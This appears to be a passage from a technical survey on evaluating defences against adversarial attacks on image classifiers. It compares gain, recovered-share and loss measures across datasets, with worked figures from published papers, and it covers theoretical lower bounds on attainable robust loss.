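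If one defence's accuracy curve is at or above the other's at every budget, that defence is at least as good by median distance, area, the index and any weighted average of accuracy. Any one of these numbers then ranks the defences correctly, though it does not give the size of the lead at each budget. If the curves cross, each defence scores higher under some weighting of the budgets, so an evaluation should show both curves in full and state which budgets matter for the application.

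A partial attack can be enough to reject a new defence. Scionis and colleagues compare a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries with an established defence's curve after 12,000. If the candidate's curve is already lower everywhere, the result will stand, because further attacks can only lower that curve. If it is higher anywhere, the candidate needs the full attack before the comparison is fair.

This shortcut assumes that the established defence's measured curve is close to its true curve. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks and warn that these do not reliably test defences with masked gradients. A defence with masked gradients could have the higher measured curve at every budget and still be less robust.

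Small crossings may also be noise. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 1.6 points, so a half-point lead that switches from one model to the other between two budgets is weak evidence of a real crossing unless a paired comparison confirms it. The crossing between Binary ABS and the network by Mądry and colleagues is much clearer, because one leads by 11 points at a budget of 0.30 and the other leads by about 19 points (by linear interpolation) at 0.34.

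## One defence, several datasets: how to express the gain

A defence's results on easy and hard datasets are difficult to compare because the undefended classifier starts at a different accuracy on each, and the attack reduces that accuracy by a different amount. A gain of 30 percentage points may recover most of the lost accuracy on one dataset and less than half on another.

### Trans-defense on three datasets

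In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested a denoiser as a defence on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They had noticed that attacks distort an image's fine detail more than its coarse shapes, so their denoiser separates the two with a wavelet transform, processes both with a transformer network and rebuilds the image. They trained the denoiser on attacked images, then retrained the classifier on its output.

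The paper describes no attack that takes the denoiser into account, so its results are probably all grey-box. An adaptive attack could lower them, as it did for defences competing with VectorDefense.

Let O, A and D be the accuracy on original, attacked and defended inputs, and let C be the accuracy on original inputs with the defence in place.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | D − A | How many more attacked images does the system get right with the defence? |
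| Recovered share | (D − A) / (O − A) | How much of the lost accuracy comes back? |
| Error reduction | (D − A) / (1 − A) | What share of the errors under attack disappears? |
| Remaining gap | O − D | How far is accuracy still below its original level? |
| Clean cost | O − C | How much accuracy does the defence cost when nobody attacks? |

For each dataset, Pramanick and colleagues give all three accuracies under one attack. These are PGD and two close relatives, BIM, which has no random start, and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum. The results for a ResNet34 classifier, in per cent or percentage points, are:

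| | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, BIM | CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Original (O) | 99.10 | 91.54 | 92.11 |
| Attacked (A) | 9.67 | 3.10 | 1.31 |
| Defended (D) | 98.37 | 88.54 | 83.95 |
| Absolute gain | 88.70 | 85.44 | 82.64 |
| Recovered share | 99.2 | 96.6 | 91.0 |
| Error reduction | 98.2 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| Remaining gap | 0.73 | 3.00 | 8.16 |

All four measures rank MNIST first and CIFAR-10 last. They agree partly because the attacks did almost equal damage, between 88 and 91 points on each dataset. A second classifier, ResNet50, gives the same order, with recovered shares of 98.2%, 96.3% and 90.5%.

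The recovered share is 2.6 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, but the error reduction is 10 points lower. The Fashion-MNIST classifier got 8.46% of the images wrong before any attack, and there is no particular reason to expect a purifier to correct those errors. Restoring the original accuracy exactly would give an error reduction of 91.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 99.0% on MNIST.

The paper does not report accuracy on original images with the defence on, so any loss of clean accuracy is unknown. The gain also combines the effects of the denoiser and the retrained classifier. With the denoiser alone, defended accuracy was 89.83% on MNIST, 79.12% on Fashion-MNIST and 68.75% on CIFAR-10, so retraining contributed 8.5, 9.4 and 15.2 points. The CIFAR-10 figure needs checking because, under all four attacks in the paper, accuracy with the denoiser alone is exactly 10.00 points above the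 accuracy listed for adversarial training, a rival method. This suggests a copying error in one of the two rows.

### When the ranking flips

The measures can disagree only when O or A differs between the results. For two defences tested on the same classifier with the same attacked images, a higher D improves all of the first four measures, so they always give the same ranking. Between datasets they may not, as in this invented example:

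| | Easy dataset | Hard dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original, attacked, defended | 99%, 60%, 90% | 90%, 20%, 55% |
| Absolute gain | 30 points | 35 points |
| Recovered share | 77% | 50% |
| Error reduction | 75% | 44% |
| Remaining gap | 9 points | 35 points |

The defence recovers more accuracy on the hard dataset, 35 percentage points compared with 30. But the attack also reduces accuracy more there (by 70 points compared with 39), so the defence recovers a smaller share of the drop.

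The absolute gain is useful for estimating how many more images the model will classify correctly with the defence. The recovered share is better for judging how completely the defence undoes an attack. Error reduction suits an application where every mistake is equally serious, whether or not an attacker caused it. The remaining gap shows how much room is left for improvement.

### The same measures for loss

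Let L_O, L_A and L_D be the mean losses on original, attacked and defended inputs. Lower loss is better, so the signs are reversed from those used for accuracy. The absolute gain is L_A − L_D, the recovered share is (L_A − L_D) / (L_A − L_O), and the remaining gap is L_D − L_O. The counterpart of error reduction is (L_A − L_D) / L_A, which measures progress towards zero loss, though ambiguous images may make zero unattainable. The harm to clean performance is the rise in loss on original inputs when the defence is on.

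Pramanick and colleagues report no losses, but Bafna and colleagues' MNIST sweep has both measures:

| Pixel budget | Recovered share of accuracy | Recovered share of loss | Loss, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 78% | 0.19 |
| 30 | 78% | 89% | 0.69 |
| 50 | 72% | 90% | 1.17 |

From 10 to 50 pixels, the recovered share of loss rises by 12 points while the defended loss grows sixfold. The share rises because the loss without the defence grows even faster. A high recovered share can therefore be due more to the undefended network's poor performance than to the defence. The remaining gap, which grows from 0.14 to 1.12, is a better guide here.

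All these loss measures need the temperature correction described in the section on defensive distillation. Even the recovered share depends on the scale of the logits, unless rescaling multiplies all three losses by the same factor.

### Small damage and unstable ratios

Suppose the original, attacked and defended accuracies are 99.0%, 98.5% and 98.8%. The recovered share is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, which sounds better than the 50% on the hard dataset above. But on 10,000 test images the attack caused only 50 extra errors, and the defence reduced the error count by 30.

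A ratio like this needs an interval. Let oᵢ, aᵢ and dᵢ be 1 if image i is correct in the original, attacked and defended condition, and 0 otherwise. If R is the recovered share, its approximate standard error is

SE(R) = sd(eᵢ) / (√n · (O − A)), where eᵢ = (dᵢ − aᵢ) − R(oᵢ − aᵢ)

If the attack caused 50 errors and corrected none, and the defence repaired 30 of them and had no other effect, the share repaired is 60%, with a standard error of 6.9 points and a 95% interval from 46% to 74%. The interval is wider if the defence also introduced errors.

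Most papers publish only the three accuracies, without the result for each image. Treating them as independent gives

SE(R) ≈ √(s_D² + (1 − R)² s_A² + R² s_O²) / (O − A)

where each s is the standard error of one accuracy. In the example, this interval runs from 8% to 112%. It is usually too wide, because all three accuracies come from the same images, but it shows how little the published figures establish. For Trans-defense the same formula gives margins of one point or less, because the attack caused thousands of errors.

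Both formulas become unreliable when O − A is close to its own sampling error, and at budget 0 the ratio is 0/0. In such cases, reporting only the absolute gain is better. When O − A is small but large enough to measure, the bootstrap is a good alternative. It repeatedly draws n images with replacement, keeping each image's three results together, and recalculates the ratio each time.

The problem is worse when the defence also lowers clean accuracy. If an attack lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, and a defence undoes that loss completely but lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points, accuracy is 2.9 points lower than under the attack with no defence. The recovered share is then −580%, and one such value can dominate an average over budgets.

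Averaging over tasks can also hide differences in how much a defence helps. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the recovered share, there called defence recovery, to evaluate agents that control simulated robots from camera images. Compression and smoothing helped considerably in a task where the agent slides a plate but much less in one where it balances a pole, probably because they blur the thin pole. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against relying on the average over tasks.

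They also subtract the recovered share under an adaptive attack from the share under a non-adaptive one, to see how much of a defence's benefit depends on the attacker not knowing about it. The difference needs to appear next to the two shares. For example, adding random noise had a smaller difference than JPEG compression only because noise recovered little to begin with.

### Equal budgets and equal damage

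The same budget can reduce accuracy by very different amounts on different datasets. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, used four L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 on five datasets. On ImageNet, every attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 70.12% to 3.1% or less, even at the smallest budget. By contrast, a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, lowered the accuracy of Hummel and colleagues' MNIST network by only 4.7 points.

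The size of the images also matters. When Pan and Zufelt shrank MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images to 14 by 14 pixels, one smoothing defence did more damage than the attacks at the three smaller budgets. They suggest that smoothing destroys too much of the little detail in such small images.

The alternative is to choose a separate budget for each dataset, so that the undefended classifier loses the same amount of accuracy. Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Robust Image Classification*, published enough data to try both comparisons. Their defence is an autoencoder trained to turn attacked images back into the originals, placed in front of a classifier trained on ordinary images. They did not test adaptive attacks. These are the results under FGSM, in per cent or percentage points:

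| | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.09 | 90.77 | 99.09 |
| Attacked | 90.77 | 47.46 | 57.53 |
| Defended | 93.72 | 70.63 | 89.45 |
| Damage (O − A) | 8.32 | 43.31 | 41.56 |
| Absolute gain | 2.95 | 23.17 | 31.92 |
| Recovered share, with 95% interval | 35 ± 7 | 53 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 |
| Remaining gap | 5.37 | 20.14 | 9.64 |
| Clean cost | 3.40 | 15.98 | 3.40 |

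The defence recovers a larger share on Fashion-MNIST when the datasets are compared at the same budget of 0.1, but a larger share on MNIST when they are compared at nearly equal damage. Both comparisons are correct, but the first depends heavily on the clean cost. The remaining gap is the sum of the clean cost (O − C) and the further loss under attack (C − D). On MNIST at 0.1, the clean cost alone is 41% of the damage, so the recovered share would be low even if the autoencoder completely removed the effect of the attack. At 0.4, the clean cost is only 8% of the damage.

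On Fashion-MNIST, 16 of the 20 points in the remaining gap are accuracy that the defence also loses on clean images. A better classifier for rebuilt images might therefore help more than a better denoiser, which is a reason to retrain the classifier, as Pramanick and colleagues did.

The clean cost also determines whether the defence is worth using at all. If a share q of inputs comes from an attacker, the defence raises overall accuracy only when

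q > (O − C) / ((O − C) + (D − A))

On MNIST, the defence gives a net benefit only if more than 54% of inputs are adversarial at a budget of 0.1, or more than 10% at a budget of 0.4. On Fashion-MNIST, the threshold is 41% at a budget of 0.1.

The table's figure of 90.77% for original Fashion-MNIST images is doubtful, because the same figure appears for attacked MNIST images and another table in the paper gives 96.03%. With 96.03%, the recovered share on Fashion-MNIST would be 48% and the drop in clean accuracy would be 21 points. The order of the three recovered shares would not change.

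Equal budgets are the right choice when something outside the classifier limits the attacker, such as how much change a person would notice. Equal damage is better for comparing how well a defence repairs a given amount of damage, but it may require unrealistic budgets. Here MNIST needed four times the budget of Fashion-MNIST to reach the same damage.

Evaluators also have to decide whether equal loss means the same number of percentage points or the same share of the original accuracy, (O − A)/O. A loss of 40 points leaves 59% accuracy on a dataset that starts at 99%, but only 30% on one that starts at 70%. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences for text classifiers, reports a relative measure called the performance drop rate. Areas under accuracy curves are also hard to compare across datasets because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, they depend on each model's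 starting accuracy.

A practical target for each dataset is the budget at which the undefended classifier has lost about half its original accuracy. Matching the accuracy loss across datasets is less informative when attacked accuracy is close to zero, as it was in the Trans-defense results, because a much stronger attack would give almost the same accuracy.

### Nine defences scored by subtraction

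In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) scored nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST by the absolute gain. Their attacker cannot see inside the system but can query it, and uses its outputs to label training images. The attacker then trains a substitute network on these images and creates adversarial examples for the substitute, many of which also fool the real system. The undefended network faces the same procedure with its own substitute. The gain therefore compares two attacks, each adapted to its target, rather than results on the same adversarial images with and without a defence.

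The table shows five of the defences under MI-FGSM when the attacker has all the training data. The undefended networks scored 25.9% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on Fashion-MNIST. All figures in the table are in percentage points, and a negative clean cost means the defence improved accuracy on original images.

| Defence | Gain, CIFAR-10 | Clean cost, CIFAR-10 | Gain, Fashion-MNIST | Clean cost, Fashion-MNIST |
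|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz-8 (eight networks that must agree) | 66.7 | 17.1 | 80.9 | 15.8 |
| Odds (statistical test on noisy copies) | 31.9 | 21.4 | 2.4 | 18.1 |
| Feature distillation (modified JPEG) | 13.8 | 21.5 | −4.3 | 8.2 |
| ADP (three networks trained to differ) | −11.2 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| k-WTA (different activation function) | −12.4 | 5.3 | −4.8 | 0.5 |

On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points under every attack. Mahmood and colleagues could not explain ADP's negative gain on CIFAR-10, since ADP was slightly more accurate than the undefended network on original images.

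A gain in percentage points does not show how accurate the undefended network was under attack. BUZz-8 gains 14 points more on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy under attack is almost the same on both, at 92.0% and 92.6% respectively. Its error reduction is also similar, at 91% and 90%. Nearly all of the difference in gain comes from how accurate the undefended networks were under attack.

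The gain can grow as a defence gets worse. An attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data reduced the undefended network to 79.3% and BUZz-8 to 99.3%, a gain of 20.0 points. When the attacker had all the data, BUZz-8 fell to 92.6%, but its gain rose to 66.7 points because the undefended network fell much further.

A defence that lowers accuracy on clean images can have a negative gain even if it doesn't make attacks easier. BaRT-10, which applies random transformations to each image, gained 12.3 points on CIFAR-10 under MI-FGSM but lost 40.5 under an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack barely affected the undefended network, which still scored 98.6%. BaRT-10 lowers accuracy on clean images by 44.1 points, enough to account for the whole loss.

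The 98.6% is higher than the same network's 92.78% accuracy on original test images, so Mahmood and colleagues probably attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. On such images, O is 100% and the recovered share equals the error reduction.

The highest possible gain also depends on the undefended network's accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that a gain of 10 points may be good when that accuracy is 85%, but that a defence should gain at least 25 points when it is 40%. These gains would remove 67% and 42% of the errors, so the second standard is easier to meet by that measure.

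BUZz and Odds may refuse to classify an image they flag as adversarial, and the test counts a refusal as a successful defence. BUZz-8 can therefore score 92.6% on attacked CIFAR-10 images but only 75.7% on original ones. A system that refused every image would score 100% under attack, a gain of 74.1 points on CIFAR-10. Evaluations of such defences should report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, on both original and attacked images.

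## Altered MNIST and the best attainable loss: how hard the dataset is

Two datasets can be equally easy to classify without an attack but differ widely in how well networks trained on them can resist attacks. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) showed this by altering the pixel values of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images while keeping them recognisable, then training new networks on each version.

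### Same pictures, different robustness

Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. Ding and colleagues made one version fully black and white by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. They made other versions greyer by smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the average of a small square around it unless the pixel was already brighter. CIFAR-10 pixels have mostly intermediate values, and a saturation formula pushes them towards 0 or 1:

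x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same. At p = 16 a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.91.

For each version, they trained one network on ordinary images and another on images attacked with PGD, and tested both on the same version. The L∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They ran the MNIST procedure on Fashion-MNIST too, and on a version that keeps only the outlines found by an edge detector. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

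| Dataset version | Ordinary training, no attack | PGD training, no attack | PGD training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, unaltered | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 3 × 3 pixels | 99.2 | 99.0 | 91.3 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered (p = 2) | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
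| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, only 0 and 1 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, unaltered | 92.7 | 81.2 | 65.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, outlines only | 88.3 | 87.2 | 86.6 |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how hard a dataset is to defend. Across the MNIST versions, clean accuracy varies by less than one point, while accuracy under attack varies by 15. Between p = 1 and p = 16 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy varies by about 2 points and accuracy under attack by about 46. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Reducing Fashion-MNIST to outlines lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points, because the outlines contain less information, but raises accuracy under attack by 21.3 points.

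Part of the effect on CIFAR-10 is probably a change of scale. Two pixels with values 0.45 and 0.55 differ by 0.1, about three times the attacker's budget of 8/255. At p = 16 they become 0.125 and 0.875, and the difference is 24 times the budget. The same budget is then small compared with the differences the network relies on.

Milder processing also affects robustness. Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 images by raising every pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4. Accuracy under attack varied widely, although ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Two photo collections with different exposures could therefore give quite different robustness results for the same training method.

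Two classification tasks can allow the same ordinary accuracy but very different robust accuracy. Suppose images of n pixels are uniformly random, and the class depends on whether the first pixel exceeds 0.5. A perfect classifier exists, but an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can fool it on a share 2ε of the images. If the class instead depends on whether the average of all pixels exceeds 0.5, a perfect classifier still exists, but Ding and colleagues prove that the attacker succeeds on at least 1 − 1/(4nε²) of the images. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the attacker succeeds on 20% of the images in the first task and at least 96.8% in the second. An invertible transformation of the images turns the first task into the second, so it preserves the best possible ordinary accuracy but greatly reduces robust accuracy.

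### Does distance between classes explain it?

Ding and colleagues looked for a property of the data that would predict robustness. One candidate was how much room the attacker has to change each pixel. A grey pixel can get lighter or darker, but a black one can only get lighter, so images made of 0s and 1s allow fewer changes. To test whether this matters, they let PGD produce pixel values below 0 and above 1. Accuracy on black-and-white MNIST fell from 98.1% to 96.1%, and accuracy on the other versions they tested changed by at most 0.3 points, so the limited room explains little about robustness.

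The second candidate was the distance between classes. For each image, this measure averages the L2 distances to the nearest tenth of all images in other classes. It then averages the smallest tenth of these values within each class. Across the altered versions of MNIST, accuracy under attack was generally higher when this distance was larger.

A larger class distance does not always mean greater robustness. Unaltered MNIST has a smaller class distance than the most lightly smoothed version but is about two points more robust. Ding and colleagues also built counterexamples by reducing the contrast of unaltered and black-and-white MNIST until their class distances matched those of smoothed versions. At a class distance of 7.12, accuracy under attack was 91.3% on smoothed MNIST, 94.6% on low-contrast MNIST and 98.6% on low-contrast black-and-white MNIST.

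The last figure is explained by the reduction in contrast needed to match the distance. Multiplying the contrast by 0.821 turns black into 0.09 and white into 0.91. An attack of 0.3 can raise black only to 0.39 and lower white only to 0.61, so a network that separates pixels at 0.5 is unaffected. Smoothed images have many pixels near 0.5, which the same attack can push across that cutoff. For L∞ budgets, the number of pixels close to a useful cutoff may therefore matter more than the distance between whole images.

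This advantage does not carry over to pixel budgets, which allow full changes from black to white.

### When two images can become one

Ding and colleagues measured how well trained networks performed, but a better network might have done better. Some pairs of images, however, limit how well any classifier can perform.

Take a 3 and a 7 that differ in d pixels. The attacker copies half of those pixels from the 7 into the 3, and the other half from the 3 into the 7. Both images are now identical. If d is 40, this takes 20 changes to each image, and in general it is possible as soon as k ≥ d/2. (If d is odd, one image needs one more change than the other.)

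The classifier sees the same input in both cases and has to give the same answer, so it gets at least one of the two wrong. Suppose it gives "3" a probability of p and "7" the rest. The average loss on the pair is then

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest at p = ½, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693; at p = 0.9, it is 1.20. A worst-case attacker can always produce the shared image, so ln 2 is a lower limit on the worst-case loss for the pair.

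The argument works for other norms if the attacker moves both images to the point halfway between them. Two images can become identical once the budget reaches half their L2 distance or, under L∞, half their largest pixel difference. Ding and colleagues note that this largest difference is nearly always close to 1, so at a budget of 0.3 an attacker can hardly ever make two images from different classes identical. The low accuracy on smoothed MNIST must then have another cause, such as the training method or the difficulty of generalising to new images. Neither widening the networks nor enlarging the training set beyond 27,000 images closed the gap.

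### The lowest attainable loss for a whole dataset

An image may conflict with many others, so the limits for separate pairs cannot simply be added up. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, solved this problem for two classes. They draw a graph with one point per image and connect two images of different classes if the attacker can make them identical. Let qᵢ be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the true class of image i under any permitted change. The lowest attainable mean loss over n images is the minimum of

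−(1/n) Σ ln qᵢ, subject to qᵢ + qⱼ ≤ 1 for every connected pair and 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1

They prove that some classifier achieves every set of values that satisfies these conditions, so the minimum is exact for the given images. For example, if one 3 conflicts with two 7s that have no other conflicts, the best values are 1/3 for the 3 and 2/3 for each 7. These give a mean loss of 0.64, and the lowest possible error is one image in three. An image without conflicts has zero loss at the minimum. The minimum mean loss is at most ln 2, because a probability of ½ for every image always satisfies the conditions.

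Bhagoji and colleagues calculated this limit under L2 for classes 3 and 7 of each dataset, with 5,000 training images per class. In the usual numbering, these are dresses and trainers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. On MNIST the lowest attainable loss stays at zero up to a budget of about 3.0, and on CIFAR-10 up to about 4.0. For Fashion-MNIST they compare it with the losses of trained networks on the training images, measured with AutoAttack:

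| L2 budget | Lowest attainable loss | PGD training | PGD training with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.305 | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| 5.0 | 0.401 | 0.451 | 0.419 |

The soft labels are the best attainable probabilities from the calculation, with a minimum for the true class. The network is trained to match them rather than to be certain of every label.

The gap is larger elsewhere. On MNIST at a budget of 3.0, where the lowest attainable loss is about zero, a trained network had a training loss of 0.106 and a test loss of 0.236. On CIFAR-10, the lowest attainable loss is zero at budgets of 1.0 and 2.0. At 1.0, the trained network's training loss also fell to zero, but its test loss was around 1 and its test accuracy was just above the 50% expected from guessing. The problem at this budget was therefore generalising to new images, not conflicts between the training images. At 2.0, test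 accuracy was below 50%.

### More than two classes

With three classes, the best attainable loss depends on whether three images, one from each class, can all be altered into the same image or only two at a time. If any two can be made identical but all three cannot, a classifier can give each true class a probability of ½, for a loss of ln 2. If all three can, the best it can do is ⅓ each, for a loss of ln 3. With ten classes, the best attainable loss can be as high as ln 10, or 2.303, which is the loss of a classifier that gives every class the same probability whatever the image.

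In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) did the corresponding calculation for the error rate. Their classifier can answer at random, so its score on an image is the probability of a correct answer. They add the condition that the scores sum to at most 1 in every group of images from different classes that the attacker can make identical.

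Checking all such groups is too slow for ten classes and a full training set. Leaving out the larger groups only removes constraints, so the result is still a valid lower limit on the error. For CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 3, adding 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four to the pairs did not change this limit. A separate upper estimate of the lowest attainable error was also close to the limit at small budgets, so pairs alone seem to be enough there.

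Dai and colleagues compare these limits with the best models whose robustness researchers have proved:

| Dataset | L2 budget | Error of the best certified model | Lowest attainable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0% |

These gaps overstate how much better a practical defence could be. Certified error counts every image without a proof as an error, even if no attack on it would succeed. The limit is also calculated on training images, which the classifier that reaches it may have memorised. However, Dai and colleagues also found a large gap on training images. For three CIFAR-10 classes, a network trained with TRADES never got much below 60% error at a budget where the limit was near zero. Guessing would give 67% error.

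*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory to cross-entropy and other losses with any number of classes. For cross-entropy, the conditions are those of Dai and colleagues, and the quantity to minimise is the mean of −ln qᵢ. The error limit is also valid for cross-entropy, because 1 − q never exceeds −ln q, but it is looser. For example, when three equally common classes become completely indistinguishable, the error limit is 0.67 and the cross-entropy limit is 1.10. The examples in the paper use only 60 points in a plane and 200 MNIST images.

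### Measuring from the attainable loss

The Fashion-MNIST figures show why a loss curve should be compared with the lowest attainable loss. Between budgets of 4.6 and 5.0, the loss of the PGD-trained network rises by 0.102, from 0.349 to 0.451. Most of this increase is unavoidable, because the lowest attainable loss rises by 0.096 over the same interval. The avoidable part of the loss grows only from 0.044 to 0.050.

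The MNIST network at a budget of 3.0 has a much lower training loss (0.106) than the Fashion-MNIST network at 5.0, but nearly all of that loss was avoidable, so it is about twice as far from the best attainable result. Ranking the two networks by loss would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by distance to the attainable loss.

The useful measure of a defence at budget k is L_D(k) − L*(k), where L_D is the defended loss and L* is the lowest attainable loss on the same images. Some of this difference may come from poor calibration, so it makes sense to fit a temperature first. Once L* exceeds the loss on original images, no defence can reach a recovered share of 100% against a worst-case attacker.

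The limit L* also helps check the attack, because a worst-case loss can't be lower than L* and a measured loss below it means that the attack missed the worst case. Bhagoji and colleagues list a training loss of 0.387 for a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 5.0, where the lowest attainable loss is 0.401. If both figures refer to the same images, AutoAttack underestimated that network's worst-case loss by at least 0.014. It may have underestimated the other networks' losses too, which would make the real gaps wider than those in the table. In a grey-box test, a loss below L* is unsurprising because the attacker isn't trying to fool the defended classifier.

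The limit rises as the sample grows, because more images produce more conflicts. On average, a sample's limit is no higher than the limit for all images of that kind, because the best classifier for a sample can be fitted to its peculiarities. Bhagoji and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where they could calculate the true limit. At small budgets the samples had no conflicts, although the true limit was already above zero. A limit of zero on 10,000 images is therefore weak evidence that a perfect defence exists for new images.

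### What is missing for pixel budgets

The theory allows any rule for what an attacker may change, including a pixel budget, but the values above all use L2. The pixel version is easy to calculate for pairs of images, because with a budget of k pixels, two images conflict when they differ in at most 2k pixels. The 60,000 MNIST training images form about 1.6 billion pairs from different classes, and counting the differing pixels once for each pair is enough for every budget in the sweep.

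The L2 results give a rough starting point for pixel budgets. A squared L2 distance is a sum of squared pixel differences, and on grey images none of these exceeds 1, so two images at distance D differ in at least D² pixels. If the 3s and 7s of MNIST have no conflicts below an L2 budget of 3.0, the closest pair is at least 6 apart and differs in at least 36 pixels. A budget below 18 pixels therefore cannot make any such pair identical. By the same argument, since the ten-class limit is zero at an L2 budget of 2.0, MNIST has essentially no conflicts below 8 pixels. On CIFAR-10 a pixel has three colour values and can add up to 3 to the squared distance, so the cats and horses have no conflicts below 11 pixels.

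Actual conflicts probably begin at a larger budget, because a pixel counts as different even if it differs by one grey level, and the edges of handwritten strokes have many such small differences. A defence that rounds pixels to black and white removes them. This helps against faint changes, but under a pixel budget it can only add conflicts. Two images that differ in 60 pixels before rounding might differ in 30 afterwards, and an attacker could then make them look the same to the classifier with 15 changes to each instead of 30. An evaluator can calculate the best attainable loss on both the original and the rounded images to see how much the rounding raises it.

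In Bafna and colleagues' MNIST sweep, the defended model's loss rises from 0.19 at 10 pixels to 1.17 at 50. Some of the loss at 50 pixels might be unavoidable under a worst-case attack, and only calculating the best attainable loss can show how much. That calculation would treat the dataset's labels as correct, although a person may already see a different digit after about 25 well-chosen pixel changes.

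### The same budget for every dataset?

For the ten-class problems, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* trains networks on attacked images with an L∞ budget of 8/255 for Fashion-MNIST, 16/255 for KMNIST and 24/255 for QMNIST. It then tests every model on the same list of budgets.

A kernel machine scores an image by its similarity to the training images. Each training image xᵢ has a weight for each class, and the class score is Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ). With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity K is exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²), which shrinks quickly with L2 distance. The study finds that kernel machines trained on ordinary images lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary networks as the budget grows, with a lead of up to 40 points in ten-class problems. These are the accuracies on KMNIST at 40/255:

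| Model | Trained on attacked images? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, logistic loss | No | 73.4 |
| Gaussian kernel, hinge loss | No | 16.2 |
| Gaussian kernel, squared loss | No | 12.5 |
| Convolutional network (LeNet) | Yes | 28.0 |
| Fully connected network | Yes | 20.1 |

The kernel alone can't explain the first result, since the three kernel machines differ by up to 61 points. The comparison also favours the kernel machine in one respect, because 40/255 is two and a half times the budget used to train the two networks. Without an attack, the logistic kernel machine is less accurate than almost all the other models, so its accuracy curve must cross those of the networks at some budget.

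The study also searched for the smallest successful change on 423 KMNIST images. For the median image, the logistic kernel machine needed a change nearly twice as large as the networks trained on attacked images. A black-box test showed no sign of gradient masking in this model. But the main attacks all used the cross-entropy loss, so a test with a margin loss or DLR would also be useful. The advantage also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, kernel machines beat fully connected networks in four of five randomly chosen pairs of classes, by at most 4 points.

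Choosing a training budget for each dataset is reasonable for comparing models on that dataset, but it makes comparisons between datasets harder. A test budget of 16/255 is twice the training budget for the Fashion-MNIST networks, equal to it for the KMNIST networks, and two thirds of it for the QMNIST networks. A difference between the three curves could therefore come from the data or from the training.

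An alternative is to scale the budgets by the distance between classes, for example by testing every dataset at half the budget where conflicts begin. Unlike a comparison at equal damage, this does not depend on any particular classifier. But it would give CIFAR-10 an L2 budget of 2.0 and MNIST only 1.5, although CIFAR-10 is much harder to defend in practice. L2 distances are larger on CIFAR-10 partly because each image has 3,072 values instead of 784. Under L∞, scaling would give every dataset nearly the same budget, because the largest difference between two images is close to 1 in all of them. The counterexamples by Ding and colleagues are also evidence against this scaling, since even versions of MNIST with equal distances differed in robustness.

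For most evaluations, it is better to keep the budgets equal across datasets, so that the attacker has the same power on each, and to plot each dataset's lowest attainable loss or error with the measured curves. If a scaled axis is also useful, the budget at which the first conflict appears is a poor unit, because one ambiguous or mislabelled image can determine it. The budget at which the lowest attainable error reaches 1% is more stable, provided the calculation uses the same number of images per class on every dataset.
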